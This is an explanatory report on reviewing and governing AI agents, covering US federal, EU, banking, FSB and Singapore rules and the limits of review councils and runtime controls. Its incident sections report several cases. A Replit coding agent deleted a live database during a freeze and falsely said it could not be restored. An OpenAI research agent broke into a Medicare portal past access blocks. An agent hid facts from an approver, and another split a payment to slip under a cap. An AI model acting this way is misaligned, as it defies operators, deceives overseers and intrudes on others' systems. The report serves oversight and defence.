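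The two companies presumably did not consider a small test a release. A retailer's engineers could make the same mistake by trying an unapproved agent on a few real customers. To guard against this, the refund agent's login stays inactive until the agent is approved.

### What a customer can take from a system card

A council that buys a model will usually receive the developer's system card and little else. The card is useful for choosing what to test. For example, the retailer can add a test based on the finding about obstacles in GPT-6.2 Astra. The engineers can delete a photograph from a customer's claim, or make the courier's record unavailable, and count how often the agent tells the clerk that something was missing. OpenAI's remedy, which was to add instructions to Codex, may not protect the retailer because the refund agent does not run in Codex.

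A card also shows roughly how a model compares with its predecessor, since the developer has usually run the same tests on both. If the supplier replaces GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra, the retailer can see which behaviours got worse and rerun its own tests of those first. Cards are less useful for comparing models from different companies, whose tests and definitions differ.

The retailer cannot get a failure rate for its own agent from the card. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is much more robust against prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it did not run those tests on the retailer's tools. A low-risk rating also doesn't show whether the agent will handle refunds correctly, because the developer's thresholds concern catastrophes.

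A model rated Critical can find unknown flaws in a hardened network, so it might also find a flaw in the coded limits that a customer's council relies on, if the agent has general tools such as a command line and an open internet connection. The refund agent has six narrow tools and no command line, so it has few ways to do this. For a coding agent on the same model, the council should ask the security team to test the sandbox itself by having the model attack it.

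## What governments and regulators require before deployment

Some organisations must follow government or regulatory rules as well as their own standards. As of December 2026, the binding rules mostly cover AI in general and classify a system by the decisions it affects. The main documents written specifically for agents, such as Singapore's framework and the security guidance from six government agencies, are voluntary. Neither the binding rules nor the voluntary documents set a numerical pass mark for agents.

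### US federal agencies

OMB memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), tells agencies to set up AI governance boards and sets out what they must do before using AI for important decisions. It applies to all executive departments and agencies, but intelligence agencies are exempt from the risk requirements, and the memorandum does not cover national security systems. The instructions bind agencies but give the public no new rights, so enforcement falls mainly to OMB.

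A deputy secretary or equivalent chairs each board, with the agency's chief AI officer as vice-chair. Its members must include people responsible for cybersecurity, data, budget, legal advice, privacy and civil rights. But the board does not have to approve each system. Vought wants officials "at the lowest appropriate level" to accept the risk, so a programme manager could accept the risk of a system that the board has never discussed.

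The strictest requirements apply to high-impact AI. A system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on matters such as civil rights, access to housing or credit, health, or critical infrastructure. The memorandum lists 15 kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, decisions on federal benefits, and federal hiring. An official who decides that a listed use does not meet the definition must notify the chief AI officer in writing.

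A system can still be high-impact if a human approves its decisions, for example when an agent recommends whether to grant a benefit and a clerk signs each decision. The memorandum also includes risks from a system that "silently declines to take an action", the problem the retailer's lawyers saw with refusals.

The definition of AI includes fully autonomous systems, but there are no separate rules for agents. The test for high impact is based on the decision, not the agent's permissions. An agent that can delete an office's ordinary working files might therefore fall outside that category, even though a council would worry about that permission.

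Before deploying a high-impact system, an agency must:

- test it in a way that reflects the results expected in real use, and prepare a plan to reduce the risks;
- write an impact assessment that covers the purpose, the expected benefit compared with the existing process, the data, the costs, the possible effects on privacy and civil rights, and the schedule for reassessment;
- have someone in the agency who did not help develop the system review that assessment;
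- get a signature from the official who accepts the risk, after that official has seen the reviewer's comments.

If a vendor will not share its model or data, the agency has to test the service from outside or send the vendor test data and get the results back. Testing from outside is safer, because a vendor that has seen the test cases could tune its system to them. Vought separately encourages agencies to check that vendors have not used the test data in training.

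The independent reviewer can raise concerns, but a federal official can read them and accept the risk anyway. The written comments do make it harder to claim later that nobody foresaw the problem. Under the World Economic Forum's playbook, by contrast, a security officer can stop the release by refusing to sign.

Agencies must also train the system's operators, monitor it after launch, provide human oversight, and offer people affected by its decisions a human review and an appeal where appropriate. The memorandum does not specify a number of tests or a passing score.

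One of the two exceptions to these requirements covers pilots that are small and short, are certified by the chief AI officer, and let people choose whether to take part where possible. The agency should still follow the requirements where practicable. A federal pilot resembles the retailer's limited release but could start with much less evidence, because the retailer tested its agent first.

The chief AI officer can also waive a requirement for a particular system, after a written risk assessment. The officer has to find that meeting the requirement would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. Only the officer can make this decision, and he or she must confirm it every year, report it to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary.

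Agencies had 365 days to document that their high-impact systems met the requirements. If a system did not meet them, the agency had to safely stop using its AI functions.

### What happened at the April 2026 deadline

The deadline was April 3, 2026. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. The article gives no totals but describes 15 agencies by name. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) is counted twice because it reclassified one system and had not finished work on another.

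| Outcome | Agencies |
|---|---|
| Reported compliance, and FedScoop identified no gap | Labor, Veterans Affairs |
| Reported compliance, but the public inventory showed unfinished steps | NASA |
| Had not documented every requirement | State, EPA |
| Changed systems from high-impact to not high-impact | Energy (two systems), EPA (one) |
| Identified no high-impact systems | National Science Foundation, Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Small Business Administration |
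| Published an inventory without risk levels | General Services Administration |
| Did not reply or publish an updated inventory | Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security |

The five agencies in the last row may have done the work without publishing it, though FedScoop concludes that a few agencies appear to have missed the deadline entirely. Homeland Security had been in a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days. It also runs Mobile Fortify, an app that identifies people from photographs and is one of the most disputed high-impact systems, so its lack of an update matters more than it would at an agency with only office software.

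The deadline probably led agencies to stop using some systems. The Department of Labor told reporters it had paused or ended every use that didn't meet the requirements. The Department of Veterans Affairs retired four high-impact systems or moved them back to the pre-deployment stage, and filled in the compliance fields for the remaining 90. Reporters could check whether those fields were complete, but not whether the tests behind them were adequate.

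Reclassifying a system is much quicker than reviewing it and removes the requirements altogether. The Department of Energy reclassified Copilot for Microsoft 365 and Copilot Studio at one of its laboratories. The change for Copilot for Microsoft 365 is easy to defend, because an office assistant is rarely the principal basis for a decision about someone's rights. But Copilot Studio is for building agents, so its risk depends on what staff build with it. A council under time pressure should ask someone outside the requesting department to check any decision to lower a system's risk tier shortly before a deadline.

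The unfinished work also tended to require people outside the project team, although this pattern comes from very few agencies. NASA had not completed its independent review or its monitoring procedures, and the State Department's inventory had no information about appeals for two systems. A project team can run its own tests, but the people it needs for an independent review or an appeals process may be busy when the deadline arrives. A council can avoid some of these delays by booking the reviewer when it registers the agent.

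More time might not have solved the problem. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop that agencies had been working on similar requirements since March 2024, under the previous administration. Many of the systems were also already in use, so enforcing the rule meant taking tools away from staff, whereas blocking a system before release only delays something nobody depends on yet.

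Waivers were rare. The Department of Energy waived the independent review of a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, but the tool should not have needed a waiver because the department had classified it as not high-impact. Some agencies may still have been unsure which systems the rules covered.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act also classifies systems by use. The high-risk group includes AI that assesses job applicants, students or borrowers, many systems for law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The refund agent is not in this group, but an agent that screens job applications normally would be.

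According to the law firm Cooley, the Act covers providers, deployers, importers and distributors worldwide if they place AI on the EU market. The testing duties fall on the provider, which is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and then sells it or puts it into service under its own name. If the retailer built a recruitment agent on a bought model for its own use in the EU, it would be both provider and deployer, so its council could not leave the testing to the model's developer.

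Article 9 of the Act requires the provider to test a high-risk system before selling it or putting it into service, and during development as appropriate. The tests must show that the system performs consistently for its intended purpose and meets the Act's other requirements, which cover accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Before testing, the provider must choose metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose.

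For the recruitment agent, one metric could be the share of qualified applicants that it wrongly rejects. The retailer might require 95% confidence that this share is no more than 5%. In a test with 300 qualified applicants, the agent could then wrongly reject at most eight. The retailer would also want separate results for men and women, since a low overall rate could hide a high one for either group.

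The retailer chose the 5% and 95% figures itself, because Article 9 contains none. A provider could therefore choose a lax threshold and still meet the requirement to set it in advance. The Act limits this somewhat by requiring the provider to judge that the residual risk is acceptable and to document how it managed the risks. A regulator can later ask why the provider considered a 20% rejection rate suitable.

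For most of the listed uses, providers assess their own systems and sign a declaration that they comply. An outside body must assess some biometric systems and many regulated products. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, keep its logs, and suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk. Public bodies and some companies, such as lenders that use AI to score borrowers, must also assess the system's effect on people's fundamental rights before they first use it.

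These high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026 for most listed uses, but an amendment known as the AI Omnibus entered into force on July 27, six days earlier, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The new dates are:

- **December 2, 2027** for stand-alone systems, which the National Law Review illustrates with AI for employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure;
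- **August 2, 2028** for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices and machinery.

If a private company's system was in service before the relevant date, the duties generally apply only after its design changes significantly. A council cannot rely on this exemption for an agent, because few agents keep the same model and tools for long.

The amendment left much of the Act in place, and the National Law Review warns companies against treating it as a broad pause. The amendment also added two prohibited uses, with the bans taking effect on December 2, 2026. Providers also have to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. If the retailer had customers in the EU, that duty would cover the refund agent's emails.

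Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have been legally required since August 2025 to evaluate those models and test them against attack. The amendment also gives the European Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). But a developer's test of a model does not show whether a customer's recruitment agent is fair, and for now the Act's high-risk rules do not require anyone to test the agent for fairness.

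### Banks and independent validation

Banks have long had specialists check statistical models that other staff built, a process called independent validation. For a model that predicts which borrowers will default on their loans, the validators examine whether the method and data suit that purpose, then compare the predictions with actual defaults. If the model predicted that 3% of a group would default and 6% did, the validators can recommend that the bank correct the model or restrict its use.

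US regulators issued guidance on model risk management for banks in 2011 and replaced it on April 17, 2026 with the Federal Reserve guidance on "effective challenge". Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists several other documents that the regulators withdrew at the same time, including the handbook booklet on the subject.

*Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, says regulators expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI but applies to other AI models, as Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* notes.

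An agent might get a score from a bank's default model, decide whether to raise a customer's credit limit, and change the account. The guidance covers the default model but not the agent. It also doesn't cover simple rule-based software that caps the new limit, because its definition of a model excludes such software. A bank that followed the guidance exactly would validate the score but could leave the agent that acts on it unchecked.

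The exclusion does not excuse banks from the review. *SR 26-2 lands*, a post by the vendor Roval AI, points to the next sentence in the guidance, under which a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for tools outside the guidance's scope. American Banker describes the outcome more critically, saying it leaves bankers to sort out many of their concerns about agents on their own.

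The guidance is not binding, so supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it. They can criticize a bank if its insufficient risk management is linked to unsafe practices or a violation of law (KPMG, 2026). In April the regulators planned to request information about banks' use of AI, including agents, so more specific guidance may follow.

### International and UK guidance for finance

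The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, covers agents in its sound practices for AI adoption. It consulted on a draft in June 2026 and published the final version, with added material on agentic AI, on October 15, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). Financial institutions can choose from 12 practices, four for the whole organisation and eight for managing AI from selection to use. The June draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (FSB, 2026), calls them a "menu" and states that they are not an international standard. Large institutions and critical uses may need stronger versions.

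For independent assessment, the draft builds on the "three lines" that banks use to manage risk. The department that runs a system is the first line and assesses it. Risk staff outside that department are the second line and challenge the assessment. Internal audit, the third line, checks whether the whole arrangement works. *Response to Consultation*, from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), summarises the draft as asking for independent checks in proportion to the risk, with testing and evaluation kept separate from development.

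The retailer, whose engineers ran most of the technical tests on their own agent, could not easily copy this in full. The FSB allows the practices to be adapted for smaller institutions and less risky uses, so the retailer's arrangement would probably be reasonable for an agent with a $2,000 daily cap.

AIUC wanted the final version to go further and call for a written conclusion on each high-risk deployment that identifies the exact system, the tests, the remaining risks, the person who decided, and the changes that would require another review. AIUC has an interest in more outside assessment because it has its own standard for agents, AIUC-1, but its proposal closely resembles the World Economic Forum's profile.

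AIUC also found an inconsistency in the draft. Several passages recommend recording an AI system's reasoning, while an annex warns that the reasoning a model displays may not match the steps it used. AIUC prefers records of what the agent did, such as its tool calls, the permissions it used and the human approvals it received. A council reviewing trajectories should likewise use the tool calls to establish what happened, and treat the model's explanation as only a clue to why.

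According to DIGIT, a large life insurer in one of the FSB's case studies discovered during testing before launch that people could manipulate its agents into trying to reach unauthorised systems, and one agent tried to delete data files. These attempts happened before the agents could damage anything important, but a single case that the FSB chose to publish cannot show how often testing prevents harm.

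The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) instead publishes examples of good and poor practice. Its *AI in financial services* (2026) draws them from supervision, contact with industry, and schemes in which firms test AI with the regulator's support. In *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*, O'Hanlon (2026) reported on November 30 that the regulator wants AI agents to have clear limits that protect consumers. The examples are not new rules, but the Consumer Duty already requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. If an agent harmed customers, a firm that had ignored the examples would find it harder to argue that it had met that duty.

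### Singapore's framework and ISO/IEC 42001

IMDA's framework is one of the most detailed government documents about agents, but it is voluntary. An organisation does not need IMDA's approval to deploy an agent, and IMDA cannot fine anyone for ignoring the recommended tests of accuracy, procedure, tool use and robustness. The organisation is still responsible under ordinary law for what its agent does. A customer can make the framework binding on a supplier by writing it into a contract.

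ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, applies to AI in general. It requires an organisation to run a management system for AI, meaning a set of policies, responsibilities and regular checks. The organisation must assess risks and effects on people, document how it verifies its AI systems, and define the requirements a system must meet before deployment. It must also conduct internal audits, have senior managers review the results, and correct any problems.

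An outside auditor can certify an organisation's management system, but the certificate does not cover any particular agent. Two certified companies could therefore apply very different pass marks to similar agents. If a supplier presents a certificate, the council should ask which of the supplier's activities it covers and still request the agent's test results.

### The main rules compared

| Rule | Who is bound | What must be tested | Who approves | What happens on failure |
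|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-21 | US federal agencies that use high-impact AI, with some exemptions | Performance that reflects real use | The official who accepts the risk, after an independent review | The agency must stop the use unless it has a waiver |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Providers, with separate duties for deployers, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Consistent performance and compliance, against metrics and thresholds fixed in advance | Usually the provider, or an outside body for some systems | The provider must correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
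| US bank model guidance | Nobody | It recommends validation of models, but excludes generative and agentic AI | The bank | No criticism for departing from the guidance alone |
| FSB sound practices | Nobody | They recommend tests in proportion to the risk | The financial institution | No penalty from the FSB, though national law still applies |
| Singapore's agent framework | Nobody | It recommends tests of the whole agent | The organisation | No penalty under the framework, though ordinary law still applies |
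| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations that seek certification or agree to it by contract | Whatever the organisation's own process requires | The organisation approves the agent, and an auditor certifies the management system | The auditor can refuse or withdraw the certificate |

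## Where reviews fail, and what has to follow approval

The retailer's council caught a weak card check before the refund agent paid out any money, and real councils can report similar catches. But nobody appears to have measured whether organisations with a council suffer less harm from their agents. A researcher would need to compare similar organisations with and without a council, using accurate incident counts, which few companies publish. A diligent council would also notice more incidents, so its organisation could look worse than one that never checked.

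### What kind of evidence exists

Hospitals offer a rough parallel, because many have a committee that decides whether staff may use a predictive model. *Current Use And Evaluation Of Artificial Intelligence And Predictive Models In US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2023 survey answers from 2,425 hospitals. About 65% used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested a model's accuracy on their own patients' data, and 44% had tested it for bias. The survey did not measure whether testing helped patients. Hospitals with higher operating margins were more likely to test, so even if patients did better at hospitals that tested, the extra money might be the reason.

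Local tests can find faults. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested a widely used sepsis model on 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. It missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, while raising alerts on 18% of all hospital stays. Hundreds of hospitals had already adopted the model. The result is a good reason to test on local data before launch, but it doesn't show that a committee would have acted on the test.

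Most of the published figures for agents come from surveys of managers. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) cites a KPMG survey in which 75% of large-company leaders named security, compliance and auditability as the most critical requirements for deploying agents. The survey measures leaders' priorities, not how many of them review an agent before release, and KPMG sells advice on the subject. Surveys by companies that sell governance software deserve even less weight, because alarming results help sell the product and "we review our agents" can mean anything from a full council to a web form.

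One controlled comparison exists, but it tested automatic checks on a simulated robot rather than a council's review of a business agent. In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) upgraded the robot's skills six times and repeated the experiment with 15 random seeds. When the system installed every new version immediately, the robot completed 72.9% of its tasks, but by the last round 60% of the activations were unsafe. When each version had to pass staged checks first, the robot completed 67.4% of its tasks and no unsafe version went live. The planted faults closely matched the faults that the checks looked for, which makes the perfect score less impressive. The experiment still suggests that staged checks can work, although they lowered task completion by 5.5 percentage points.

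The case for councils therefore rests mostly on reasoning and on individual incidents. The ways in which reviews fail are better understood.

### Agents that avoid review

A council can examine only the agents that someone submits, as the Bing test in India showed. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) point out in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* that anyone who can call an AI model from a program can create an agent. Controls that cover only registered agents therefore reach "the compliant subset, which is not the interesting one".

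They propose searching for agents in code, on servers and among issued logins, then comparing the results. A running program that has a login but appears in nobody's code is a serious problem, while an agent that exists in code but never runs is a minor one. Their company, Aurite AI, has written software for this search but has not yet connected it to its live product. The retailer could start more simply, by comparing its monthly bills from AI developers with its register of agents.

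Some teams avoid review because it is slow. *Who Signs Off Before the Agent Ships* (2026), a blog post from the governance vendor Kovrr, describes teams that face a six-week committee review, build what they need anyway, and call it a script. The post offers no data, but the incentive is easy to see, and the federal agencies that reclassified systems around their April deadline had a similar incentive.

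Queues can also grow fast. Suppose the retailer's council can review four agents a month but receives ten requests a month. After six months, 36 requests are waiting, and a new one will wait nine months. If seven of the ten are simple agents that can skip full review because they fit a pattern the council has already approved, such as "searches internal documents, changes nothing, contacts nobody outside", the council has only three to review each month and no queue forms.

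Kovrr proposes sorting requests by whether the agent can take an action that nobody can undo, and whether it reaches data or decisions that affect people outside the organisation. If both answers are no, the agent gets a light check within a day. This sorting can fail because builders answer the questions themselves, usually with the agent's purpose in mind. Software should therefore enforce the limits they claim, for example by issuing a read-only login. The council can also pick a few of the lightly checked agents each month and review them in full.

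Pre-approved patterns also help with agents that exist for a single task. Oswal and Cadeddu argue that if a person has to register each agent before it acts, staff will either skip registration or wait in line for it. The council can instead approve the pattern once, and software can give each new agent a login that expires within minutes.

### Reviews that approve everything

A review can also change nothing. Kovrr's test is whether the council has ever refused an agent. If every submission in two years has passed, someone else is probably making the decisions. The test is a little crude, because a team that knows the council's standards may fix or drop a bad proposal before submitting it. A fairer test also counts agents that the council sent back or approved with limits.

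Kovrr also distinguishes a reviewer who can record a concern from one who can stop the release. It accepts that a business may overrule an objection if a named person signs the decision. It recommends that reviewers base a refusal on missing evidence, because a team can easily dismiss "this seems risky", whereas "nobody has measured how long it takes to revoke this agent's access" gives the team a task to finish.

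Approval can become routine after launch too, when people approve individual actions. Kaptein and colleagues warn that a reviewer faced with "a wall of context under time pressure" may only rubber-stamp the action. The agent can also mislead a careful approver. Forrester's *Does Your ‘Agent Governance’ End Up Governing Everything But The Agent Itself?* describes an agent that recommends a supplier based on price, delivery and past dealings but omits a pending lawsuit and a failed quality audit, so the manager reasonably approves. One remedy is for the approval screen to show facts taken directly from the company's records beside the agent's summary.

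Other councils approve too much because nobody on them can judge the evidence. Kovrr would ask for five facts that a non-specialist can check:

- every system and data store the agent can reach;
- which of its actions nobody can undo;
- whose identity it acts under;
- how long it took to revoke its access in a test;
- who is responsible for it and what will cause its retirement.

Kovrr argues that teams answer a request for facts but negotiate over a request for a judgement, and the reviewer usually has less time to negotiate. The list is a sensible minimum, but it would not have revealed that the refund agent handles damaged goods badly. A council therefore still needs someone who can read test results, even if it has to borrow that person from another company.

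Non-specialists also need to be careful with reports that a control is working. While building their own product, Oswal and Cadeddu found that a program meant to verify records had checked nothing for fifty days, yet reported that it was ready because it had found no errors. A council member with no technical training can still ask to watch the control block a forbidden request.

### Approved agents that change

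Any part of the refund agent can change after the council approves it. Oswal and Cadeddu point out one that is easy to overlook, the short description of each tool that the model reads when choosing what to call. Ordinary checks on software components do not cover these descriptions. If an engineer changes "use for confirmed losses" to "use for reported losses", the agent may pay more refunds, although no code or version number has changed.

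The remedy is to record the exact text and version of every part at approval, and have software check the live agent against that record each day. This doesn't work for an agent that another company runs. Forrester notes that a buyer may see none of the agent's code, instructions or plans, only what the supplier claims about its behaviour. The contract then has to require the supplier to give notice of changes, and the buyer has to rerun some of its own tests regularly in case the supplier doesn't.

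### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with an AI coding agent from Replit. He had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent then reported that the data could not be restored. Lemkin tried the restore function and it worked.

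Lemkin was trying out the tool personally, and public accounts do not mention a council or any formal review. The effect of a review can therefore only be inferred, but the inference is fairly strong. A permission review begins with what the agent's login can change, and this agent's login could change the live database. If the agent had been given a copy to work on, the deletion would have been harmless. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced afterwards that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

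A runtime control could also have prevented the loss by rejecting every deletion during the freeze. The freeze instead relied on what Baracaldo calls "Pretty Please" enforcement. If a restore had been rehearsed, Lemkin would have known that the agent's report was wrong, though the loss would still have occurred.

### The Medicare portal breach

The second incident happened at an AI developer, OpenAI. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and messages tabled in the Australian parliament. On June 19, 2026, Australian time, an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government institute, it turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal run by the agency Services Australia.

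The agent found that, without an account or password, it could make the portal's server run instructions sent through the public reporting page. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. The AI Incident Database adds that the agent reportedly got past repeated access blocks. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The prime minister also said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed "at this stage", according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

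OpenAI's staff had documented the incident by August 12, after a search of billions of past runs. They emailed Services Australia on September 10, 83 days after the breach. The email went to an inbox for public tip-offs, where it sat for almost 36 hours. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later agreed that the breach might never have become known without that email, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports.

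OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) places the incident within "internal training and evaluation". A council that reviews agents before deployment would not normally see such a run. Information Age's timeline begins with the breach, so it does not show whether anyone had reviewed the agent's internet access beforehand.

The most useful build-time check would probably have been on the test environment. If the agent could have reached only a list of approved sites, or saved copies of them, a research task could not have turned into an intrusion. This is again inference, and it assumes that the restriction had no flaw. The task also shows the danger of sorting agents by purpose. An agent that reads public statistics on health spending would pass both of Kovrr's questions if its builder thought only about the assignment, even though an open internet connection would let it do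 far more than read.

A monitor could have paused the agent while it was running, after a few refused requests, since a legitimate research task seldom requires getting past a block. OpenAI has since added similar monitoring. Kwon told the inquiry that it lets staff stop training immediately if a model misuses the internet, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI imposes new precautions following breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026).

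Finding incidents afterwards is slow and expensive. By October OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day on having its models search about 50 petabytes of records, and had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents.

### Is agent governance mainly a runtime problem?

Both incidents could support the view that councils focus their effort at the wrong time. Oswal and Cadeddu argue that governing agents is a runtime problem, mainly because a model chooses each action and its details as it works. A reviewer can read the code that sends email, but the recipient and text of each message do not exist until the model generates them. Agents also appear and disappear too quickly for manual registration, and staff create them without telling anyone.

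They derive five functions from the questions an organisation has to answer about any action. Discovery establishes that the agent exists. Identity proves which agent is acting. Governance, in their narrow sense, decides whether the action may go ahead. Attestation keeps a record that an outsider can verify. Supply chain covers what the agent is made of and whether that has changed. They argue that none of these can replace another. For example, an agent with a compromised component could still identify itself correctly, request only permitted actions and leave a perfect record.

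Kaptein and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, but they start from the observation that many violations lie in a sequence of actions. Reading a confidential database may be fine, and so may emailing a client, but emailing the client after reading the database may leak the data. An access list cannot catch this, because it permits or forbids each action regardless of what came before.

Forrester describes an agent that is asked to pay $5,000 under a policy that caps each payment at $1,000. The agent makes five payments of $1,000, and each one passes the check. Several agents can also violate a policy together, as when five of them each send a customer the one message a day that the policy allows.

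Kaptein and colleagues propose a program that scores every action before it happens. Each policy j gives a probability of violation:

π_j(agent, steps so far, next action, shared state) → a number from 0 to 1

The shared state records relevant facts about the organisation's other agents, such as which of them has read confidential files. If v is the combined score, then:

v = 1 − (1 − π_1)(1 − π_2)…(1 − π_n)

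Depending on the combined score v, the program lets the action through, pauses it for a correction or a person's approval, or blocks it. If the chance of a violation is scored at 10% under each of ten policies, the formula gives a combined score of 65%, so an organisation with many cautious policies may block a lot of legitimate work. In the product that the paper describes, the scores are not yet true probabilities and only indicate how serious a concern is, because nobody has enough labelled records to calibrate them.

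Somebody or something has to check actions as they happen, but the runtime argument is less convincing as a reason to demote the review before launch, because people have to write the policies before runtime checks can apply them. The retailer's payment system applies the cap on each order's total at runtime, but the council found the loophole in the original cap by reading a draft. Forrester describes vendors who solve the $5,000 problem in much the same way, by tying each payment to an invoice and allowing only one per invoice.

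Some requirements can only be settled in design. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that an agent able to run its own code could act outside the program meant to check it, and that the remedy is to restrict code execution in the infrastructure. Someone has to decide on that restriction before the agent starts, just as someone has to decide beforehand whether the refund agent may refuse claims at all.

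Runtime checks also have drawbacks. According to Oswal and Cadeddu, the checks delay every action, require an extra program alongside every agent, and take several times as much code for the first agent. If the checking service fails, every agent that depends on it has to stop. Oswal and Cadeddu consider simpler checks sufficient where an agent has a small, fixed set of actions, deals with nobody outside the organisation, and will never have to prove its conduct to an outsider. The refund agent meets only the first condition.

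Both papers come from people with a commercial interest. Oswal and Cadeddu work for Aurite AI, and Kaptein and Khan are affiliated with Kyvvu, whose product their paper describes. Neither paper measures whether runtime governance reduces harm, so the evidence for it is no better than the evidence for councils.

### Deciding where each requirement belongs

Koch and Wellbrock offer a way to settle the dispute one requirement at a time. Their test asks four questions:

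- **Observability:** Can the system see the event before or as it happens?
- **Decidability:** Is the rule clear enough for software to apply?
- **Timeliness:** Can the system step in early enough to reduce the risk without ruining the task?
- **Attestability:** If enforcement is imperfect, can someone reconstruct afterwards whether the rule held?

If the answers to the first three questions are yes, the requirement is a candidate for a runtime control. If any of them is no but the fourth is yes, the organisation should rely first on audits. Rules that depend on contested values or on context need human judgement. The remaining requirements, for which nobody can observe or reconstruct the relevant facts, have to be addressed in design, for example by choosing a different supplier.

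Two of the retailer's requirements come out very differently:

| | Refunds on an order may not exceed $200 | Refusals must treat customers fairly |
|---|---|---|
| Observable in time? | Yes, each request shows the order and the amount | Partly, since one refusal is visible but a pattern is not |
| Decidable? | Yes, by adding and comparing | No, people disagree about what is fair |
| Timely? | Yes, before any money moves | No, the pattern appears after many refusals |
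| Attestable? | Yes, from the payment records | Partly, from the claims and decisions on file |
| Where it belongs | A runtime check in the payment system | Human judgement, with regular audits |

The clerk who confirms each refusal can catch an unreasonable one, but sees one case at a time and may not notice that the agent refuses customers with poor English more often. The second requirement therefore also needs an audit. If a council tried to turn "be fair" into a blocking rule, the rule would stop the wrong cases. Koch and Wellbrock call such requirements misplaced runtime rules. In their example, a purchasing agent's rule against unapproved suppliers also blocks a legitimate emergency purchase because nobody designed an exception.

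The test depends on judgement, and its developers have not checked whether different people would place the same requirement in the same category. A council can check this by having two members apply the test separately, then discuss any requirements they categorised differently.

### Releasing in stages

A new version that passes the release gate can be tested further before full operation. Qin and colleagues put a stage called shadow deployment between the sandbox and live use. The new version receives real inputs, but the system records its proposed actions without carrying them out. In their simulation, shadow runs revealed 40% of the faults that the sandbox had missed.

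For two weeks, the refund agent could read all 300 daily messages and propose a decision on each, while clerks handled the customers as usual. If the agent and the clerks disagreed on 6% of the 4,200 cases, senior staff would have about 250 to examine, and some of the mistakes would turn out to be the clerks'. The team cannot learn from this shadow run how customers respond to the agent's emails, because nobody receives them. That requires a small live release, such as the one the council approved for one request in ten.

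New runtime policies can go through a similar stage. Kaptein and colleagues recommend letting a new policy flag actions without blocking them at first, so that the team can see how much legitimate work it would have stopped. This suits a policy about unusual wording in emails, but it would be reckless for the card check, which has to block from the first day.

The World Economic Forum's playbook treats each later increase in an agent's authority as a promotion, earned with evidence from live operation. The council should write down the conditions for these increases at the original approval. Otherwise the department may ask for more authority for the agent after one good month, before anyone has agreed what results would justify it.

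### Monitoring after launch

According to the playbook, staff should be able to reconstruct any consequential event from start to finish. Koch and Wellbrock specify the minimum record for an action that changes something. For a refund, it would hold:

- the agent's identity and the limits of its authority;
- the version of the policy that applied, and the decision under it;
- the state of the order at that moment;
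- the exact amount, card and order in the request;
- any human approval or exception;
- the payment system's reference number;
- a link to the full trajectory.

It is important to log the state of the order when the agent acts. If a parcel turns up two days after a refund, the log should show that it was still missing when the agent paid. Kaptein and colleagues add that such logs contain the data they are meant to protect. They suggest keeping basic facts about each decision where auditors can read them, and keeping customers' messages under stricter control.

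Oswal and Cadeddu recommend logging any blocked attempt at an undefined action, because it shows what the agent is trying to do. They keep one entry for each type of action so that an agent that retries endlessly doesn't fill the log.

Some changes are too gradual for any single action to look wrong. Suppose the refund agent made errors in 2% of its cases at launch, and clerks now grade 50 randomly chosen cases a week. Over four weeks they should find about four errors in 200 cases. If the error rate rises to 6%, they should find about 12. An alarm set at nine errors would go off by chance about 2% of the time, and would catch the rise about 85% of the time. The two rates would be much harder to tell apart using a single week's 50 cases.

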